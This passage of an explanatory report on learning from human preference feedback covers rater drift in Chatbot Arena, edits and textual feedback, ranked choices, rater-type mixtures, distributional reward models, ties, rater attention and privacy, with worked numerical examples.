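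To find unchanged models, the researchers used versions that companies had labelled with a date and promised not to alter, along with models whose files anyone could download. This gave them 106 models in 2,231 pairs. The analysis gave each pair its own baseline:

chance of a both-bad vote = baseline for that pair + b × months since May 2023

The baseline accounts for any lasting difference in quality between pairs of models, so b measures only how verdicts on the same two models changed. Voters judged 14 pairs often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share of "both bad" verdicts rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

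Voters might have become stricter, but they might also have asked harder questions, or the website might have changed. The researchers repeated the analysis in many ways to separate these explanations.

| Comparison | Rise in both-bad votes, points a month |
|---|---|
| All unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Allowing for the content and length of the conversation | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
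| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Between one change to the website and the next | 1.03 |
| Same voter, over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| Voters' first recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise within the same voter suggests that individuals became harder to please, not that stricter people replaced more lenient ones. Newcomers also arrived with higher standards than earlier ones had, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one vote didn't make people harsher in the next, so the change seems to have built up gradually.

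The stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed roughly flat in 2024. This estimate is fairly precise, allowing for a total change of at most about two points in either direction. Both-bad votes rose by about 14 points over the same period. The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023, falling by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, but there is little data from that time.

The evidence for stricter voters is strong but indirect. The log contains no prompts, so the researchers had to rely on labels such as language, difficulty and whether a prompt involved code. These labels explain only a small part of why people reject both answers, and prompts could have become harder in ways the labels don't capture. Frequently repeated prompts showed a similar rise of 1.61 points a month, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. Each voter's identifying code is also tied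 to a network address, which several people may share.

Even if the voters did change, the votes can't show whether they raised the standard an answer had to meet or read more carefully and noticed faults they used to miss.

### What drift does to training data

A developer who pools rejections from different years can draw the wrong conclusion about which answers are better. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of both-bad votes rose slightly, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, across all Arena votes, including those on models that changed.

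A reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could make the same mistake. If raters were easier to please in 2023 than in 2024, the model might learn to prefer features of the answers rated in 2023 for that reason alone.

Drift can also affect comparisons, depending on how the developer treats votes without a winner. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and the share of votes that pick one falls from 70% to 56%, about the same as the fall in the Arena between January and August 2024. If the developer drops ties and both-bad votes, the reward gap stays at 0.69. If the developer counts each of them as half a win for each model, the gap shrinks from 0.48 to 0.38, although neither model has changed. Dropping these votes protects the reward from drift but exaggerates how many raters have a preference.

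### Re-anchoring rejections

Chen and colleagues propose measuring the drift with models that don't change. A platform keeps some old models in use and records how often voters reject them each month. It then subtracts the change in those rejections from the figures for other models:

adjusted both-bad share = observed share − change among the reference pairs

If the share of rejected pairs rises from 15% to 25% for a new model and by nine points for the reference pairs, subtracting those nine points gives the new model an adjusted share of 16%, so only one point of the increase is specific to that model.

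The researchers tested the adjustment on 18 models with many votes, estimating the monthly changes for each model from pairs that didn't include it. Before the adjustment, both-bad votes on these models' pairs rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and 17 of the 18 models showed a clear increase. Afterwards, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, but three models still had a clear upward trend and one had a clear downward trend.

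The correction doesn't depend on knowing why rejections rose. If everyone had started asking harder questions, the reference models would also have received more rejections, and subtracting their increase would have removed that effect. But users can send new kinds of prompts, some of which may be harder for old models than for newer ones. Chen and colleagues suggest fixed pairs of prompts and answers as a stricter reference, because neither could change.

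A developer who collects thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on single answers could do something similar by occasionally showing users answers from an old model, though some people would then get worse answers than the current model could give. This would correct only for changes that affect all users equally. If users who want short answers became stricter while users who want long ones did not, subtracting the average change would undercorrect for the first group and overcorrect for the second.

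Developers may not want to remove all the drift. If people now use chatbots for more demanding work, an answer that was good enough in 2023 may be inadequate today, and a chatbot trained to the old standard would disappoint them. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the adjusted and raw figures, and storing the date of every verdict so that developers can tell which standard it reflects.

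## Which extra questions recover what was lost, and at what cost?

Edits and written comments can show what a rater wanted instead, and several verdicts from the same person can show who disagrees with whom. Asking whether each answer is acceptable can show whether any was good enough. All of these take more of the rater's time or reveal more about the rater, and researchers have tested most of them only on feedback from machines or simulated people.

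### Edits and written comments

A user who edits an answer shows directly what they wanted. In the example of running with a cold, the 30 raters who want the short answer S would shorten the current answer R, and the 30 who want the long answer L would add exceptions to it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) calls edits a natural form of feedback and considers them as preferences, supervision and rewards. A developer can treat the edited version as preferred to the original, train the model to imitate it, or score the original higher the less the user changed it.

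Scoring an output by how much raters change it loses the direction of the edits, since both camps might change R by the same amount. Training a model to imitate the edits keeps the direction, but a model trained on all 60 would write S half the time and L otherwise, and whichever it wrote, 70 of the 100 raters would prefer R. Edits therefore help most when the developer also knows which kind of user is asking.

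Comments take less work than edits. NVIDIA's reward models gained little from raters' written reasons, but Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, train the language model itself on feedback in words. Their method, ALT, works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A feedback provider attaches a phrase to each answer, such as "very toxic" or "nontoxic".
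3. Training teaches the model to reproduce each answer when its phrase comes before the prompt.
4. The developer puts the desired phrase before new prompts, collects the answers and repeats the process.

One test used an automatic toxicity score to choose among five phrases for training GPT-2 Large, an old model. The trained model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, and the most toxic of the 25 averaged 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Quark, a similar method that marks five levels with arbitrary symbols, the average was 0.148. A phrase for one of five levels contains no more information than a symbol for it, so the improvement probably came from the model's existing knowledge of what the words mean.

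Abadal Lloret and colleagues also report 62% less toxicity than with standard reinforcement learning (PPO). This comparison is less reliable because PPO's score came from an earlier version of the scoring service. When they rescored the same Quark model with the newer version, its toxicity score fell from 0.196 to 0.148.

On summaries of forum posts, ALT matched PPO with 19,000 training prompts instead of 116,000, winning half of the comparisons that GPT-4 judged. Quark won 36% with the same number of prompts. But when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote free-form comments in place of the fixed phrases, the trained model won only 33% of comparisons with PPO and did no better than before training. The researchers noticed that GPT-3.5 Turbo's comments on the same summary sometimes contradicted each other. Of the kinds of feedback tested, free-form comments are the closest to what a human rater would write,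 but no human wrote any of the feedback in these tests.

### Choosing among several answers

Developers can also ask raters to choose from a longer list. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, present Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, which trains a language model directly on a rater's favourite from a list, or on the top few in order. One version uses the same extension of the Bradley–Terry model as the earlier examples with three options. Another depends only on the order of the answers:

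chance of choosing y is proportional to φ^(number of better answers on the list)

φ is a number between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5 and there are three answers, raters choose the best one 57% of the time, the second-best 29% and the worst 14%, however far apart the answers are in quality.

In the main test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, and a reward model ranked them. The table shows how often AI judges preferred the trained models' answers to those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Each benchmark uses a different reference model, so scores can be compared only within a benchmark.

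| Feedback used | Training method | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of five | DPO | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% |
| All pairs implied by the top two | DPO | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% | – |
| Best and worst of five | Order only | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| Best of five | Extended Bradley–Terry | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
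| Best of five | Order only | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% | 25.4% |
| Top two of five, in order | Extended Bradley–Terry | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 24.9% |
| Top two of five, in order | Order only | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% |

The best method scores 12.8 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval. About two-thirds of that gain comes from the new training method, because the order-only version gained 8.5 points using the same pairs as DPO. The other 4.3 points come from the richer answers.

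The extended Bradley–Terry version is a closer test of the richer answer, because with two options it is identical to DPO. Learning from the best of five raised its AlpacaEval score by 7.8 points, but by only 0.1 after correcting for length, so much of the improvement may come from longer outputs. With GPT-5-mini as the second judge on Arena-Hard, neither version improved on DPO by learning from the top two.

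More comparisons alone don't explain the gains. Splitting each top-two ranking into every pair it implies gives seven comparisons per prompt, but training on these pairs produced the lowest scores in the table and took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5. The order-only method also matched DPO's AlpacaEval scores with roughly 40% of the training data.

The experiment doesn't show whether longer lists save raters any effort. DPO's pairs were the best and worst of five answers, so a rater would have had to look at all five to pick them. Asking for the top three or four didn't clearly improve on the top two, and Tang and Feng suggest that lower ranks are harder to judge. A single reward model also did all the ranking, so there were no groups of raters with different preferences for the longer lists to reveal.

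### Sorting raters into types

Chidambaram and colleagues use repeated verdicts from the same person to find groups of raters with similar tastes. Their method, EM-DPO, combines DPO with expectation–maximisation, a standard way to fit data from a mixture of unknown groups. The developer chooses the number of types, and the method then alternates between guessing which type each rater belongs to and training a model for each type:

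1. Start with one copy of the base model for each type and a rough first grouping of the raters.
2. For each rater, calculate how well each type's model predicts that rater's verdicts, and turn the results into a probability for each type.
3. Update each type's share of the population, then retrain its model on everyone's verdicts, weighted by the probability that the rater belongs to that type.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until little changes.

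The probability in step 2 is

P(type k) = share of k × P(rater's verdicts, if type k) / total of this product over all types

Suppose two types of rater are equally common, and their models predict that they will pick the shorter answer 80% and 30% of the time, respectively. A rater who picks the shorter answer once has a 73% chance of belonging to the first type. After three such picks, the chance is 95%.

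In a test based on international opinion polls, the researchers simulated 1,500 people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each making 32 two-way choices. The method had no data on anyone's country. The model for the best-matching type predicted British choices more accurately than a single DPO model did (71.0% against 68.1%), and Pakistani choices slightly more accurately. It was slightly worse for Indonesia and Mexico, so the average barely changed. The gain was largest for Britain, the smallest group at 15% of the population.

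In the earlier test with invented personalities, EM-DPO was no better on average than a single model when people chose between two options. Adding a third option raised EM-DPO's accuracy for the two opposed personalities by about five points on average. A three-way choice gives any method more data, but a simpler method that grouped people by the text of their choices gained only about 1.5 points. Most of EM-DPO's improvement therefore seems to come from being able to tell the personalities apart.

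### Merging the models

A developer who can't tell which type a new user belongs to needs a single model. Chidambaram and colleagues choose the one that minimises the worst group's regret, where

regret of group k = average reward from group k's own model − average reward from the merged model

Both averages use group k's rewards. In practice, training alternates between giving more weight to groups with high regret and running DPO on the reweighted verdicts, with the usual penalty for drifting from the base model.

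For example, suppose 80 raters value a short answer at 1 and a medium one at 0.7, while the other 20 value them at 0 and 0.6. The short answer has the higher average value, 0.8 against 0.68, but it leaves the smaller group with a regret of 0.6. The medium answer leaves the larger group with a regret of 0.3, so the method chooses the medium answer.

This protects minorities, but it would choose the same answer if the second group had one person instead of 20. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many types the developer looks for and whether those types really exist.

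On the opinion polls, merging reduced the worst regret to 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single DPO model and 3.54 for combining the group models equally. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26, in the same order. The results list four groups for the personality data, which had only three personalities. The regrets are for groups that the method inferred, which may not match the real ones.

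### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, looks for signs of disagreement without tracking raters. The reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean m(y) and standard deviation s(y), and

P(y over z) = Φ((m(y) − m(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²))

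where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters will prefer y. If both standard deviations are 2, it predicts 64%. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to fit the comparisons.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. To measure the effect of not knowing which criterion applied, they calculated

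explained share = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within an answer's range)

The explained share was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness data, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for one trained on both. A second version of the method, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, showed the same pattern, with shares of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The method therefore detected the conflict, although the absolute numbers depend on which version a developer uses.

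They then scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalises answers that do well on one criterion and badly on the other. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. The second version did so 32% of the time with average scores, but only 13% with the bottom of the range. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68%.

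That caution suits dangerous requests better than matters of taste, since it would also penalise a joke that half of raters love and half dislike. The method can't distinguish lasting disagreement from careless mistakes, because both widen the range. It also doesn't show which raters are on which side. This may be one reason the similar models Zhang and colleagues tested were only slightly better than chance at finding pairs that divided raters.

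### Training on ties

Developers often discard ties because DPO has no place for them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replace the Bradley–Terry model with two older models that include ties. The simpler one, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, assumes that raters notice a difference only if it is large enough:

P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z) − a)

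P(tie) = 1 − P(y over z) − P(z over y)

The researchers set the threshold a to log 3, or about 1.1, so that two equally good answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. With a reward gap of 2, the better answer wins 71% of comparisons, the other wins 4%, and 25% are ties. During training, a tie moves the two rewards closer together.

They tested both models on translation and summarisation. For translation, a language model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored them. The two versions furthest apart in quality counted as a clear preference and the two closest as a tie. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO worsened results on both tasks. The new methods performed about as well with ties as DPO did without them, and stayed closer to the base model.

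The new methods also recognised ties better. On unseen translations, ordinary DPO trained without ties identified 33% of tied pairs, while the method based on Rao and Kupper's model identified 72%. Ordinary DPO usually treated one of two equally good translations as an almost certain winner. However, the Rao and Kupper method identified only 75% of clear preferences, compared with 87% for ordinary DPO.

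A tie still doesn't show whether either answer was acceptable. To find out, a developer could add the question "Is this answer good enough?" and model the replies as

P(acceptable) = σ(r(y) − t)

The comparisons would then determine the gaps between rewards, and the new question would determine their level. A reward of t would mean that half of raters accept the answer. If two answers both had rewards far below t, the developer would know to look for a third. Raters' standards can drift, so the developer would have to re-estimate t from time to time.

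Abstentions need their own category, because treating them as ties would pull the two answers' rewards together even if one answer contained a serious error that the rater didn't know enough to spot.

### Raters' time and attention

Richer questions can backfire if raters answer them carelessly. Leaving aside habits such as choosing the first answer, Xing models the chance that a rater prefers y to z as σ(attention × reward gap), where the reward gap is the one the rater would see after careful thought. An even split can therefore mean either that the two answers are equally good or that raters missed an important difference.

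The information that one verdict provides about the gap is

attention² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance of preferring y. When the split is close to even, halving attention therefore cuts the information to about a quarter. Xing also derives a minimum number of verdicts for telling which of two answers is better. If the true gap is 1 and the developer accepts a 5% risk of error, the minimum is 4 verdicts at full attention, 14 at half attention and 325 at a tenth.

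A few careful verdicts can therefore provide more information than many hasty ones. If spending three times as long on a comparison doubles a rater's attention, the developer gets about four times the information for three times the rater time. Ranking five answers produces ten comparisons, but if raters skim and are half as attentive, those ten provide at most as much information as two or three careful ones.

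Developers can't measure raters' attention from verdicts alone, because the same votes could come from raters who examined a small gap closely or raters who barely noticed a large one. The calculation shows how costs grow as attention falls, but developers would need experiments with real raters to learn how much a longer list or an extra question reduces attention.

### Privacy and linked verdicts

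Finding out who disagrees with whom usually requires keeping records about individuals. The poll-based test of EM-DPO used 32 choices per simulated person, on subjects such as politics and religion. A similar dataset from real people could reveal their beliefs even without their names, and sorting people into types would make those beliefs easier to infer. Written comments and edited emails may identify people more directly.

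Some methods need much less. To estimate how much reward gaps vary among raters, Shirali and colleagues need only two verdicts per person, so a developer could give each pair of verdicts a random code that links it to nothing else. They then use the variance of the gaps to correct DPO:

P(y over z) ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gaps

Here σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function, which measures how sharply the curve bends.

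Suppose half of raters have a gap of 4 between two answers and the other half have a gap of 0. The average gap is 2, and under DPO's formula a gap of 2 means the better answer is chosen 88% of the time. It is actually chosen 74% of the time, because the effect of a strong preference levels off. Fitting DPO to these choices would therefore give an average gap of only about 1.05. With the correction, the formula predicts 72%.

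In a simulation with three types of rater, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected method favoured the options with the highest average reward. But the correction is an approximation, and it doesn't identify which raters are of the same type.

### When full feedback still goes to waste

Even a developer who collects verdicts from every type of rater on every pair faces a trade-off. Shirali and colleagues study methods that train a language model directly on verdicts, as DPO does. They want the method to be consistent, meaning that with enough data it finds the model with the highest average reward across all rater types, after subtracting the penalty for drift.

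One consistent method uses only unanimous verdicts. Suppose one rater of each type compares y and z. The chance that they all prefer y is the product of σ(gap) over the types, and the chance that they all prefer z is the product of σ(−gap). Since σ(gap)/σ(−gap) = exp(gap), dividing one product by the other gives exp(sum of the gaps). Among unanimous panels, therefore,

share preferring y = σ(number of types × average gap)

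Enough unanimous panels thus reveal the average gap exactly, but such panels may be very rare when raters disagree strongly. If two types prefer y 95% of the time and two others prefer it 5% of the time, fewer than one panel in 200 will be unanimous.

The researchers prove that no method of this kind can do better by using the other panels. With more than three equally common types who follow Bradley–Terry models, every consistent method must discard every panel that disagrees. The proof covers training losses that depend on the prompt and answers only through the probabilities that the trained and base models assign to them.

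A simulation tested the unanimous-panel method with three types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The method's agreement with the true average reward was 71.7%, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. To get enough data, the simulation drew new verdicts on each pair until all three types agreed, which wouldn't work with real people who hold firm and opposite views.

A developer can avoid the waste by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores, and using the averages to relabel the comparisons for DPO. This method uses all the data and is consistent if the reward models are accurate, but it requires training and storing a model for every type.

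### One model still has to answer

Knowing more about the raters can change which answer is best, even if the developer releases a single model that has to give one answer. In the earlier example of feedback on a poem, two populations produced identical comparisons, but the natural compromise was B in one and A in the other.

The developer can also personalise the answers to avoid having to choose. EM-DPO produces a model for each type of rater, and the calculation that assigns raters to types could also assign a new user after a few verdicts. Abadal Lloret and colleagues suggest that future versions of ALT could use different phrases for users with different preferences. Personalisation suits tone and length, but Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be better when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

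Asking the user requires less stored data. In the running example, "Do you want a quick answer or the details?" would separate the two camps without a record of anyone's past choices. But it adds an exchange to the conversation, and users would soon get annoyed if the chatbot asked every time. A reward model that predicts a spread of scores could help the chatbot ask only when people are likely to disagree, although current models aren't very good at predicting this.

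When everyone must get the same answer, the developer can at least state which rule decides it. Shirali and colleagues favour the average reward, partly because adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change its predicted comparisons and so shouldn't change the decision. Suppose one group values X at 3 and Y at 1, while another values X at 0 and Y at 1. A rule that maximises the worst-off group's reward would select Y. If we add 5 to both of the second group's values, the same rule would select X, although nobody's preferences have changed. X has the higher average both times.

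Minimising the worst regret also passes this test, because the constant cancels when we subtract one of a group's rewards from another. So the mathematics doesn't determine whether we should maximise the average or protect the group that loses most. Averaging gives more weight to people who feel strongly, such as the low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

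Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question and say that policymakers might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. They also argue that nobody should use the resulting model to represent what the public wants, even if the developer has estimated everyone's rewards correctly.
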